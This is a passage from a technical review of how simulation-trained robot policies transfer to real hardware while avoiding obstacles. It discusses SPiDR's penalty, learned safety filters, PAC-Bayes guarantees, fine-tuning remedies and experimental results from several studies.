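SPiDR offers two explanations for why budgets of 0 and 7.5 both failed. The first is that common training algorithms struggle with a budget of zero. The one used here found no policy that met it, so that result reveals more about the algorithm than about the idea of lowering the budget. The second explanation is more fundamental. A smaller budget demands the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, so the policy may become more cautious where it was already safe and still take the fast corner. SPiDR's penalty, by contrast, depends on the state and the action. However, the experiment tested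 only two budgets, and a value between 0 and 7.5 might have worked.

A uniform margin can also be a distance. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a drone policy that stayed almost entirely clear of obstacles in the simulator where it trained. Across 100 flights in a more realistic simulator, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1 in the training simulator, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests enlarging the simulated obstacles during training by a corresponding margin. Such a margin is easy to understand and check, since 10 centimetres would have covered the worst case seen.

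The paper does not report training with the larger obstacles. The original policy had no intrusions on a real drone, but it was tested there on only ten of the 100 cases. A drone that intruded on one flight in ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten flights without an intrusion.

### What SPiDR's guarantee depends on

As and colleagues prove that a policy will meet its budget on the real robot if it is trained with an ideal penalty, calculated from the largest mismatch between the real robot and any of the simulations. In practice SPiDR uses the penalty λv, and the guarantee holds only if λv is at least as large as the ideal penalty.

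They show that a suitable λ makes this likely if the mismatch is bounded, the real robot behaves much like the average of the simulations, and the simulators' predictions always differ by at least some minimum amount. Even then, their bound on the mismatch includes a residual term that grows with the distance between the real robot and the simulations, and the disagreement v does not measure this term.

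The assumption about minimum disagreement excludes the most worrying case. If all the simulators make the same wrong prediction, v is close to zero and the penalty for relying on that prediction is very small. In Sadeghi and Levine's experiment, for example, no comparison between the simulated hallways could have revealed that the glass door was missing from them. Disagreement shows how much the outcome depends on the parameters an engineer chose to vary, so it is a good stand-in for the simulator's error only if the important errors come from those parameters.

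The choice of λ is just as important, because the theory requires a large enough value but gives no way to calculate it without real data. As and colleagues recommend first estimating the typical size of v in simulation, then picking a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The engineer then tests policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. On the race car, the team tested λ = 65, 60, 55 and 45, as well as 0, which is plain domain randomisation. The policies with λ = 45 met the budget and still drove well.

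As and colleagues used real results to choose λ, which weakens the claim that SPiDR transfers "zero-shot", even though no policy was trained on real data. If every policy had its five runs, comparing the five values of λ on the race car took 125 real runs. A team that could make only one attempt would not know that a λ of 45 was enough.

As and colleagues reply that the order of the tests preserves safety, because a cautious enough first value of λ makes the first run on hardware safe, and later runs only recover performance. This defence is reasonable, and their cautious policies did meet the budget on both robots. However, it depends on an engineer guessing a safe starting value from experience, and anyone who keeps lowering λ will eventually exceed the budget. "Zero-shot" therefore describes the learning accurately, but the final balance between safety and performance came from trials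 on the robot.

Tangri and Calliess make the related objection that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular policy in the place where it will run. To certify a policy, they propose a test called Dejavu, which requires recordings of another policy already operating safely in the real environment. The test uses these recordings to estimate the new policy's cost, giving more weight to recorded action sequences that the new policy would choose more often. It then calculates an upper limit on that cost and approves the new policy only if the limit is within the budget.

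The accuracy of the simulator does not affect this guarantee. In the experiments, the settings allowed at most a 10% chance that any policy in an unlimited series of updates would break the limit. The method needs a great deal of data. Two of the three simulated tasks allowed up to 10 million recorded steps, which would take a robot more than 11 days of non-stop running at ten steps a second. The method also assumes that the environment does not change over time. An engineer moving a robot out of the simulator for the first time may have no safe policy to record, except perhaps a slow, hand-written one.

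### Safety filters

SPiDR trains the policy to be cautious before deployment, while a safety filter corrects the policy's mistakes as the robot runs. The filter must still predict danger correctly on hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, warns that a robot can still complete its tasks after transfer from simulation even when its safety mechanism intervenes too late.

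Before testing their robot, Corsi and colleagues used software to prove that 77.1% of the possible inputs were safe, and a filter handled the rest. The filter prevented all collisions in 18 real trials and changed the policy's action on only 7.8% of steps. The proof holds for the real robot only if its safety sensors are properly calibrated. With a filter like this, safety depends on a few sensors instead of the whole simulator, and the sensors are much easier to check.

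In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) worked on a harder version of the problem. Their four-legged robot had to cross furnished rooms using colour camera images and the distance and direction of the goal. It had no map or depth measurements, and so no simple sensor reading on which to base a filter, so they trained the filter too.

They used two policies. A task policy heads for the goal, and a backup policy does nothing but keep away from obstacles. To train the backup policy, they used reachability analysis, which asks whether a robot can still avoid danger from where it is. For each situation and action, a network estimates the smallest clearance the robot will have from now on if it takes that action and then does the safest thing at every later step. With s′ as the next state, the rule for training this estimate is

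V(s, a) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′, a′)}

where g(s) is the current distance to the nearest obstacle and the maximum is over the next actions a′. As γ approaches 1, the value becomes the smaller of the present clearance and the best clearance the robot can still achieve later. Hsu and colleagues began with γ = 0.8, which makes the network concentrate on immediate danger, and gradually raised it.

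Suppose the robot is 60 centimetres from a table, and the task policy's next action is to drive straight ahead. The network predicts that after this step even the sharpest turn would pass within 5 centimetres of the table. The required clearance is 10 centimetres, so the filter rejects the action and the backup policy steers. If the predicted clearance were 20 centimetres, the filter would let the robot continue, even though it is heading for the table.

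Unlike the accumulated cost in SPiDR, this measure depends on the worst moment of a run, so a long, safe journey cannot offset a collision. It also lets the network learn from near misses. Two earlier methods trained their filters only on whether the robot had hit something, and those filters often detected danger only when the robot was very close to an obstacle. In tests across five simulated settings, the new filter reduced collisions by 26% to 54% compared with those methods.

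The required clearance was hard to set. In realistic simulated rooms, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of runs with a clearance of 0.05, 78.6% with 0.10 and 76.2% with 0.15. The robot passed dangerously close to furniture when the clearance was too small, but when it was too large, the backup policy sometimes steered the robot away from one obstacle and into a tight corner it could not escape.

### The "lab" stage was also a simulation

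Hsu and colleagues split the training into two stages before the real tests. The first, "Sim", used 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture and a randomly tilted camera. The second, "Lab", used 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts and furniture. They state that these rooms were also simulated, despite the stage's name. The robot did no learning on hardware, so the results are evidence about zero-shot transfer, not physical retraining.

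The task policy has an extra input, a list of random numbers that Hsu and colleagues draw at the start of each run. Different numbers produce different habits, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. After the first stage, they froze the networks. In the lab stage, they adjusted only the probabilities of drawing different numbers, so that habits that suited realistic rooms became more common. The filter was active throughout.

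Limiting the changes in this way makes it possible to calculate a guarantee with PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that predicts how well a learned system will do on new examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In its basic form, the guarantee is

R(new rooms) ≥ R(lab rooms) − √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

R(lab rooms) is the average score in the N lab rooms, for example the share of runs without a collision. KL measures how far the lab stage shifted the probabilities of the different habits. A large shift increases the deduction because the policy may have adapted to the quirks of those rooms. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues chose δ = 0.01, so there is at most a 1% chance that an unlucky selection of lab rooms makes the guarantee false.

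The deduction depends most on the number of rooms. Even with no shift, it is about 20 percentage points for 100 rooms and about 7 for 1,000. Hsu and colleagues therefore needed at least a few hundred rooms for a useful guarantee, which is why they simulated them. They calculated the published figures with a slightly tighter version of the formula.

In the real tests, the robot ran three times in each of ten chosen places in a university building. The table compares the results with the guarantee and with those of a version that had no filter or backup policy.

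| | Guaranteed minimum | New simulated rooms | Real rooms (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With filter: no collision | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |
| With filter: reached the goal safely | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| Without filter: no collision | 30.4% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Without filter: reached the goal safely | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% |

With the filter, the robot collided in 4 of 30 real trials, compared with 17 without it. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, and it supports the use of a filter trained entirely in simulation. The new filter's advantage over one of the earlier filter methods, which had 10 collisions in 30 trials, is less certain. In one of the ten places, the new filter kept steering the robot away from the middle of the room, and the robot did not reach the goal in any of the three trials there. With a smaller required clearance, it reached the goal.

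Every real result in the table is above the guaranteed minimum, and Hsu and colleagues regard this as confirmation of the theory. But the guarantee is about new simulated rooms of the same kind as the lab rooms, and they say that it assumes no difference between the lab rooms and the real ones. To make this assumption plausible, they used realistic furniture, matched the simulated camera to the real one, based the simulated motion on measurements of the robot, and picked real places that looked about as difficult as the lab rooms. Good results in those places show that the simulation was realistic enough there, but they cannot extend the statistical guarantee to rooms that differ from the simulated ones.

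The guaranteed minimum of 70.8% is also low, since it allows collisions in almost three runs out of ten. And because it is an average over rooms, a robot could meet it by never colliding in most rooms and colliding on every run in the others.

SPiDR allows for wrong dynamics on a familiar course, while the PAC-Bayes guarantee allows for the limited number of rooms in training but assumes the simulator is accurate. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies with large test facilities could run the lab stage in real buildings. The guarantee would then be based on real rooms, so simulator errors could no longer invalidate it. But this would still take hundreds of rooms, and the robot would be learning on hardware, protected from collisions mainly by a filter trained in simulation.

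## The view that the robot must also learn on the hardware

Domain randomisation and SPiDR both begin with an engineer listing what the simulator may have wrong. Supporters of physical retraining argue that no such list is complete, and that a robot practising in the real world doesn't need one. If the floor is slippery, the robot practises on a slippery floor, whether or not anyone thought to vary the floor in simulation.

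Training on the robot also corrects the policy for the simulator errors that affect the robot's behaviour, without anyone having to identify them first. A simulator may have the lighting, friction and motor delay all slightly wrong. If only the delay makes the robot clip corners, the failures in real runs occur at corners, and the learning algorithm changes what the policy does there.

Some simulator errors would remain even if an engineer knew about them. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hammering in a nail, where no choice of settings makes a simulator reproduce the impact accurately. Robots also change with use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) includes worn motors and faulty sensors among the reasons for letting a policy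 keep learning after it leaves the simulator.

Real data are scarce, however, and collecting them means letting an unfinished policy control the robot. A network trained on a few thousand images of one corridor may simply memorise it. The closest early test on obstacle avoidance dealt with this by using simulated and real data for different purposes.

### One hour of real flight

In *Generalization through Simulation*, Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) set out to fly a Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone about 9 centimetres across, along corridors using one small greyscale camera. The drone kept a constant height and a constant speed of 0.3 metres per second, so the policy only chose how sharply to turn, four times a second.

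Kang and colleagues' simulator contained 3D scans of real buildings, which gave it plenty of visual variety, but its physics were crude. The simulated drone was little more than a camera that moved exactly as commanded, whereas the real one drifts because of air currents and imprecise sensors. They therefore used simulation to learn perception and real flights to learn control.

They first trained a network on 17 million steps in 16 simulated environments, with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The network's early layers turn each image into a shorter set of numbers, and training shapes those numbers to describe whatever helps predict a collision. They then used the simulation-trained policy to fly the real drone in a single corridor for an hour, collecting 14,000 steps of data.

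Finally, they built a second network. They copied the early layers from the first one and froze them, so that training on the small real dataset could not overwrite what the network had learned in simulation. They trained the remaining layers only on the real flights. The second network takes the latest camera images and a sequence of 12 planned turns, and predicts the reward at each of the next 12 steps, which cover three seconds or about 0.9 metres of flight. A search program uses these predictions to choose the best of many sequences. The robot makes the first turn in that sequence, and the search starts again.

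Kang and colleagues tested each policy on five flights in a straight corridor that was not in the real training data. They recorded the time until a collision, up to 86 seconds. The distances in the table are approximate, calculated from these times and the constant speed.

| Training | Median time to collision | Distance | Share of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 16.5 s | 5 m | 19% |
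| Simulation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0 s | 2 m | 7% |
| The same, with the image layers frozen | 6.5 s | 2 m | 8% |
| Real flights only | 7.8 s | 2 m | 9% |
| Perception from simulation, control from real flights | 85.8 s | 26 m | 100% |

With the combined method, the robot flew about five times as far as with the simulation-only policy, which usually crashed at doors. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continued the original training on the real data, made the typical flight shorter than with the simulation-only policy. Its results also varied widely. With the image layers frozen, at least one of the five flights lasted more than a minute, but at least three ended within 6.5 seconds.

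Two comparisons in the table show that, at least in this corridor, the combined method needed both the perception learned in simulation and its own learning rule. The policy trained only on real flights used the same kind of prediction network but lacked the simulated perception, and it failed. The fine-tuned policy with frozen image layers had that perception but used a different learning rule, and it also failed.

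Performance also depended on how the image layers had been trained. When Kang and colleagues used layers trained to classify ordinary photographs, the median flight lasted 9.5 seconds. With layers trained only to compress the simulated images, it lasted 21.0 seconds. A network trained to avoid collisions had learned much more useful features, even though the simulator's physics were crude.

In three harder tests of five flights each, the combined method succeeded in four flights with the camera tilted down, three in a curved corridor and four in a zigzag one. The simulation-only policy failed in all 15. Some of the combined method's failures in the curved corridor were collisions with a glass door, which Sadeghi and Levine's drone had also failed to avoid. The simulated drone could fly through many of the simulator's glass doors, and the hour of real flight included no glass doors to correct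 this.

That failure limits the general argument for real data. An hour on the robot exposes only the errors that occur in that hour and place. Drift affects every second of flight, so an hour is plenty to learn about it. But the robot meets glass doors only on some flights, and it has to hit some to learn about them by trial and error. Kang and colleagues expected further real data to fix such mistakes, but they did not test this.

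### Why a good policy can get worse

A policy that works fairly well when first transferred from the simulator can deteriorate as soon as it starts to learn on the robot. This is a common problem, and Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned policies are an example. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, in which As and colleagues compared walking policies from 128 and 8,192 simulations, mainly studies this problem and its remedies.

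The learning algorithm has three parts. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network, which estimates the total reward that will follow a given action in a given situation. The replay buffer stores past steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

After each practice run, the program adds the new steps to the buffer and draws random samples from it. It trains the critic by moving its estimate for each sampled action closer to the sum of the reward that followed and the critic's discounted estimate for the next situation. It then adjusts the actor to favour actions that the critic rates highly. The actor never learns from the rewards directly, so it can only be as good as the critic's estimates.

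A critic that was accurate in simulation may be wrong on the robot, even about familiar situations, because the same action now has different consequences. Suppose a simulated car earns 10 points by braking one metre before its goal and 9 by braking earlier. On the real floor, the car slides past the goal when it brakes late and earns only 4. The critic still estimates 10 points for late braking, so training makes the policy brake late more often, and perhaps even later. The car then slides into places it rarely visited in simulation, where the critic's estimates are even less reliable.

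The new runs contain the data needed to correct the critic, but the correction takes many updates. If the actor changes after every one of them, it keeps adjusting to the critic's inaccurate estimates and keeps changing the data that the critic has to fit. The result is what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". They produced it deliberately with a simulated race car by slightly changing the dynamics. With the ordinary algorithm, the critic came to overestimate the value of many actions as the car's performance fell. When they changed the training, most of the critic's errors stayed close to zero.

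Kang and colleagues had avoided the problem in another way. They trained their second network to predict only the rewards that the drone recorded over the next three seconds. The training targets did not include the network's own estimates, so its mistakes could not feed back into its training. However, the network could not plan beyond three seconds.

### Three remedies for the downward spiral

As and colleagues kept a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and changed how they fed and timed it.

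The first change is to begin retraining with a mix of old and new data. Half of each training sample initially comes from earlier data and half from the new runs, and the share of new data then rises to 100%, so the critic adjusts gradually. The old data can come from the simulator or from earlier sessions on the robot. Simulator data reflect the wrong dynamics, so the program phases them out, but in these experiments they made early learning faster and more stable.

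Performance also improved over the four successive sessions that As and colleagues ran on each robot, as later sessions reused more data from earlier ones. The total retraining time therefore includes all four sessions, because the fourth benefits from robot time spent on the other three.

If nobody has kept the old data, the second remedy is to run the simulation-trained policy for a while before updating anything, so that the critic starts learning from a reasonable number of real steps instead of a handful. As and colleagues used 20 runs for a robot arm, and five each for a walking robot and a race car. The arm learned well even without this preparation, but the other two robots performed noticeably worse without it.

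The third remedy is to update the actor less often and in smaller steps. As and colleagues derive a limit on how much a faulty critic can distort one update of the policy:

distortion ≤ β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's initial error, measured as its distance from the best fit to the data in the buffer. M is the number of critic updates before each actor update, and q is the largest fraction of the error that can remain after one critic update. β is the actor's step size, and C measures how strongly the actor's update depends on the critic.

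If each critic update leaves at most a fraction q = 0.9 of the error, an error of 10 falls to at most 9 after one update and at most 1.2 after 20. As and colleagues used M = 20 critic updates per actor update, and in simulated tests they also cut the actor's step size β from 0.0003 to 0.00001. Together, these two changes make the limit on the distortion more than 200 times smaller. They also slow learning, because the actor changes less often and moves a thirtieth as far each time.

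The formula is an approximation for small errors, and the benefit of waiting depends heavily on q. If q is 0.99, 20 critic updates may still leave 82% of the error. Even a critic that fits the buffer perfectly may give incorrect estimates for the robot, particularly while half the data still come from a simulator with the wrong dynamics.

The hardware results support the advice to update the actor less often and in smaller steps than the critic. When As and colleagues updated both equally often and with the same step size, none of the three robots improved, even with data collected beforehand. With delayed and smaller actor updates, all three improved. The team carried out more than 100 training runs on real robots, with three seeds for each experiment, which is an unusually large amount of evidence for this field.

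The tasks were to pick up a cube, follow speed and turning commands, and park a car. The simulation-trained arm usually found the cube but often failed to grasp or lift it. After about ten minutes of training, including time to reset the robot and send data over the internet, the arm succeeded almost every time. For this result, As and colleagues give only a description, without a number of trials. The car overshot its goal at first but later learned to stop faster and more accurately.

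The walking result is weaker evidence that retraining is necessary, because As and colleagues limited the speeds the robot practised in simulation so that it would have something left to learn on the hardware. Without this limit, the policy trained in 8,192 simulations had walked well with no retraining.

None of these experiments tested obstacle avoidance. They measured reward, not collisions, and people reset the robots and kept them safe during training. The car's reward depended on its progress towards the goal and the smoothness of its driving, with no penalty for collisions. A policy trained with a safety limit usually needs another critic to estimate future safety cost, and the same reasoning suggests that this critic could also be wrong when first used on the real robot. If it underestimated the safety cost of passing close to an obstacle, the actor would learn to pass closer, at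 least until enough real data corrected the critic.

### Air hockey with built-in limits

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the robot safe throughout retraining, even if the critic's estimates were wrong. Their robot, a seven-jointed KUKA arm, had to hit an air hockey puck into the opponent's goal, and a trial counted as a success if it scored.

The policy scored in 87% of trials in simulation (Liu's talk on this work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives 86%) but in only 12% on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but scoring requires a precise angle, and small errors in the simulated arm and puck were enough to spoil the shot. The table's uneven air flow also pushed the puck off course, more on the right side than on the left. An engineer would be unlikely to include such a local quirk in a simulator.

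Training then continued on the real table for 3,000 shots over about 24 hours, with a second robot arm returning the puck after each one. Liu and colleagues tested the policy in 100 trials after every 500 shots. By the end it scored in 71% of trials, compared with 30% for a conventional planning program. The policy also improved on the right side of the table, so it had learned to allow for the drift. Liu and colleagues estimate that learning the task entirely on the real robot would have taken more than 100 hours, so training in simulation first was still worthwhile.

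In the first test during retraining, after 500 shots, or roughly four hours, the policy scored less often than the 12% it had started with. Liu and colleagues had already retrained the critic on 100 runs collected with the policy unchanged. They attribute the drop to the critic, which still needed more updates to reflect the real table. A team that had only an afternoon with the robot would have ended up with a worse policy than the one it had trained in simulation.

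The 21 limits on the arm's movement did not depend on the critic or on the policy's skill. Fourteen kept the joints within their range, five kept the mallet on the table surface and inside its edges, and two kept other parts of the arm from hitting the table. In effect, the arm had to avoid one large obstacle that never moved.

To enforce them, Liu and colleagues write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot, and add a number μ for the room that remains:

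k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

If the mallet is 10 centimetres from the edge, k is −10 and μ is 10. Before the policy's output reaches the motors, the program converts it into a movement that keeps k + μ at zero. The closer μ gets to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, so the arm has to slow down as it nears a limit, as it does with Yang and colleagues' safety filter.

That filter changed only the movements that broke its rule, whereas the conversion here applies to every action, so the policy can try random movements while it learns and each one should still stay within the limits. The method therefore needs no backup policy or safe starting policy, but it requires known limits and an accurate model of how the robot moves.

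In tests on the real table, the largest violation of any limit was close to zero, even after 500 shots, when the policy's scoring had fallen to its lowest. Liu and colleagues report this result only for the tests, not for the 3,000 practice shots between them, when the policy was experimenting more and a safeguard of this kind matters most.

In a simulated version of the task with an accurate model of the arm's speed, the robot broke a limit in about 0.1% of training runs, mainly because it updated its action only 50 times a second and the motors did not follow their commands perfectly. Violations generally became more common when the model overestimated how fast the arm could move, so it is safer to underestimate this speed. With an overestimate, the program commanded movements that the arm could not perform, such as pulling away from an edge in time.

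Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than a table, and Liu and colleagues also tested the method on these, in a flat simulated arena where a simple hand-written policy steered a robot among them towards a target. The results table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached the target in time and without a collision. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs with ten obstacles moving in circles.

| Obstacles' top speed, compared with the robot's | Exact speeds known | Speeds estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to stand still |
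|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| Equal | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| One and a half times | 87% | 58% | 24% |

A real robot among people would be in the middle column at best, because it has to estimate speeds from its own sensors. Some failures occurred because the robot had no safe movement left by the time several obstacles closed in. The method considers only the next moment, so it can let a robot enter a gap that is about to close. Liu also warns that engineers have to choose the limits beforehand and check them carefully for each task.

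The air-hockey result therefore supports two claims. Real practice can recover most of a skill that was almost completely lost in the move from simulation, and a robot can practise within fixed limits if its surroundings are simple enough to describe in advance. If an engineer had left an obstacle out of the limits, the arm would have had no more protection from it than Kang and colleagues' drone had from the glass door.

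### Using the simulator as a guide

Retraining in the air-hockey experiment took a day, partly because the critic from the simulator gave poor estimates for real shots. Yin and colleagues use such a critic in a way that does not require it to be accurate. A simulation may get the force needed to drive in a nail wrong but still correctly show that the hammer should be above the nail before it comes down. They therefore keep the simulator's estimates of which situations are promising and use real data to learn how to get from one to the next.

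Their method changes the reward at each step to

new reward = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the ordinary reward, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. V is the total future reward that the simulation-trained policy would expect from a situation, according to the simulator. Yin and colleagues freeze V during retraining. If a push moves a puck from a situation worth 5 to one worth 7, and γ is 0.99, the robot earns an extra 1.93 straight away. It doesn't have to finish the whole task before finding out that the push was a good idea.

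They also make the robot plan only one or four steps ahead on real data and rely on V beyond that. This makes training much easier, because the robot only has to learn which short movements lead to better situations.

This works if the real robot can always find an action that makes enough progress according to V. One example from Yin and colleagues is a pendulum with extra friction. The motor commands from simulation would be wrong, but a stronger push could still produce the same swing, so V would remain a good guide. V might be a poor guide for a car on a slippery floor, since no steering command can restore the missing grip.

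Yin and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg into a hole, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Policies transferred straight from simulation did poorly on all five, including those trained with extensive domain randomisation. The new method reached 100% success on hammering and pushing within an hour of retraining, and 70% on insertion within two hours, though the rates are reported without the number of trials. Ordinary fine-tuning learned more slowly, and performance often got worse before improving.

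Yin and colleagues disagree with As and colleagues about using simulated data during retraining. Yin and colleagues found that it did not help, so they used none. Both teams may be right, because the frozen V already contains much of the information from the simulator, whereas the algorithm used by As and colleagues could get that information only from its starting networks and the simulated data. Neither team ran the other's method under the same conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

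None of the five tasks involved avoiding obstacles. Yin and colleagues confined the gripper to a box-shaped area where it could not hit the table dangerously. The tasks also depend on precise contact, which simulators reproduce especially badly. A robot that avoids obstacles should not touch anything, so it may need less correction. Lucchi and colleagues' wheeled robot, for example, did well without retraining.

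The method might even be risky for obstacle avoidance. The arm received five commands a second, so a four-step plan covers less than a second. If V came from a simulator in which robots could pass through glass doors, it would give a high value to situations just in front of a glass door. The penalty for a real collision would affect the plan only in the last second or so, which may be too late for a heavy robot to brake.

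### Programs that improve after a few trials

Two systems from 2026 learn by revising programs or written instructions rather than adjusting thousands of numbers in a neural network, so a single failure can lead to a specific repair.

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software. The agent first builds a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph. There it invents tasks for itself and develops tools for seeing and handling objects, along with notes on when they work. A language model then uses these tools and notes to write a short program for each new task.

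The robot then tries the task five times in the real world. After each trial, the agent replays the same program in the simulator and corrects the simulator until it reproduces the important parts of what happened. The agent then proposes several explanations for the failure and writes a repair for each. It tests all the repairs in simulation before choosing what to run on the robot, so each real trial supports many simulated ones.

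The five trials took about ten minutes per task. Hu and colleagues then tested the resulting tools in ten physical trials for each of three tasks. The robot moved plates into a box in all ten trials, folded a towel in eight, and scanned the barcodes on two objects and put them away in eight. In total, it succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, while the best of four other methods succeeded in three.

A larger test used a second simulator in place of the real robot. On barcode scanning, the tools from the first simulator almost always failed at first, but improved sharply after a single trial and repair. After five trials, the full method succeeded in 85% of 175 tests, compared with 58% for a version that made repairs without first trying them in simulation. The first simulator therefore helped choose between repairs, even though its errors had made the first attempts fail.

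In *RoboBridge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained network for the fine movements of a robot arm. They leave the network unchanged and revise a written procedure that specifies which operation to use, in what order, and how to check that it worked. After a run, a language model proposes adding, replacing or deleting part of the procedure. The system tests the revision and keeps it only if the robot does the task better. The system develops the procedure in simulation first and continues to revise it on the real robot. Li and colleagues evaluated the system in simulation with 100 trials for each combination of a task set and a type of change, such as swapped object positions.

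Both systems handle objects, and neither tests obstacle avoidance. Tracing a failure to one line of a program would be useful after a collision, because an engineer could read the repair before the robot ran it. But a rule that kept every repair that improved task success would also keep one that did so by making the robot squeeze past a chair, unless contact with the chair counted as a failure.

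## How much safe behaviour survives the move to hardware, and what causes the losses

The case for practising on the robot depends on how much safe behaviour a simulation-trained policy loses without that practice. To measure the loss, researchers have to run the same policy in simulation and on the robot and count the same outcomes in both, which few do. Some projects only demonstrate their robots, and some count real trials but leave out the simulated result.

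Two further projects have figures for both. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the BARN Challenge, a contest in which teams program identical wheeled robots to drive through dense fields of obstacles. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take a retractor, the metal tool that holds a surgical wound open, from a surgeon's hand. This is a grasping task, but they also counted unwanted contacts.

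| Study | Robot and task | Measure | Simulation | Real robot | Trials (simulated, real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucchi and colleagues | Wheeled MiR100 crossing an area with three obstacles | Reached goal; hit obstacle | 93%; 3% | 95%; 5% | 100, 100 |
| He and colleagues | Wheeled robot among eight cylinders | Reached goal; hit obstacle | 98.3%; 1.7% | 90.0%; 8.0% | about 50, 500 |
| Ikeshima and colleagues | Arm reaching past spheres, four versions | Reached target without contact | 56–78% | 40–70% | 100, 10 per version |
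| Xiao and colleagues, winner of the simulated round | Wheeled Jackal in narrow gaps between boxes | Reached goal without collision | at least 96.6% | 22%, after adjustments on site | 500, 9 |
| Wang and colleagues, full design | Arm taking over a retractor (grasping) | Grasped the retractor | 94% | 90% | 50, 50 |

When policies move from simulation to hardware, the results range from a slight improvement to a loss of more than three quarters of the successes. Because the results vary so much, the causes matter more than the average.

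### A steady safety rate and more collisions

VIA, the method developed by He and colleagues, had a success rate 8.3 percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation, and extra collisions account for 6.3 of those points. Successes and collisions add up to 100% of trials in simulation but only 98% on the robot, so about ten of the 500 real trials ended in some other way. These were presumably timeouts, because a run could end only at the goal, in a collision or after 300 steps, though the results table has no row for timeouts.

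The "safety rate" is the share of states that pass the formal check, not the share of runs without a collision. Overall, it stayed at about 99%, but it rose from 99.6% to 99.9% in successful runs and fell from 94.4% to 91.0% in runs that ended in a collision.

He et al. attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and to delays in carrying out commands. Their check covers only small sensor errors, up to 0.01 in each input, and its model of the robot's motion includes no delay. A robot that turns too late and hits a cylinder can therefore pass the check at almost every step.

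They also measured how much the network's commands could vary under those small sensor errors. From simulation to the real robot, the range of possible speeds grew only from 0.019 to 0.020 metres per second, and the range of turning rates from 0.087 to 0.099 radians per second. This is good evidence that the network stayed about as stable on the robot as in simulation. It suggests that the extra collisions came from larger sensor errors or from how the robot carried out its commands, but He and colleagues did not test either cause separately. They also switched from a simulated TurtleBot3 to a larger Jackal robot, which may have made some gaps harder to judge.

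The size of the increase is uncertain too. If each of the five trained versions drove its ten simulated routes once, a collision rate of 1.7% means about one collision in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. He and colleagues do not say how the 500 real trials were divided among versions and routes, and the spread they report around the averages from the real trials would also fit five groups of only ten trials each.

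### Real results with nothing to compare them to

*Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning* (Chaffre, Moras and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually large number of real trials for its time. A wheeled robot had to reach a target in a 7-by-7-metre room containing four boxes. A depth camera gave the policy only ten distances per frame, all within a 58-degree field of view.

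They trained nine policies in simulation, using three kinds of camera input and three kinds of training. They trained some policies only among fixed obstacles, and others only in a room where some obstacles changed position between runs. The rest went through three stages, starting in an empty room and moving to a harder room each time they succeeded often enough.

Each policy then had five sessions of 100 real runs. The best policy succeeded in 47% of its runs and the worst in 17%. Staged training gave the best result with every kind of input, although in two cases it beat the next best policy by only 3 or 4 percentage points. It brought no improvement in simulation, so an engineer comparing only simulated scores would have had no reason to use it.

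Chaffre and colleagues stress that these success rates are conservative. A supervision program monitored the robot for collisions, stopped the run and drove the robot back to its starting point, which allowed hundreds of trials with little human help. Because of its safety margins, the program may have stopped some runs in which the robot would have passed a box safely. The margins were the same for every policy, so the policies can still be compared fairly.

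The best policy failed in 53% of its runs on the real robot, but this figure combines collisions and timeouts, which Chaffre and colleagues do not report separately. They also do not report success rates in simulation. However, a policy in staged training had to succeed in more than 80% of its last 100 runs in the second room before entering the third, so the best policy had probably done far better in simulation than 47%.

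Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and transferred them to a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with a lidar. They ran ten real trials in each of four arrangements of stationary obstacles. The robot succeeded in 35 of the 40 trials, with ten, ten, eight and seven successes in the four arrangements. They do not report whether the five failures involved contact.

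Salimpour and colleagues also trained the robot to avoid moving obstacles. They started with stationary ones because the robot failed when it faced both kinds from the start. In the real tests, people walked beside the robot or stepped suddenly into its path. The published routes show the robot steering around them, but the researchers give no success or collision counts for these tests. They report that their policies often struggled with moving obstacles whose size, speed or direction differed from those in training. After the real tests, they changed how the policy sampled the lidar so it would account for narrower moving obstacles, and this change required further training.

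### Noise, missed obstacles and delay

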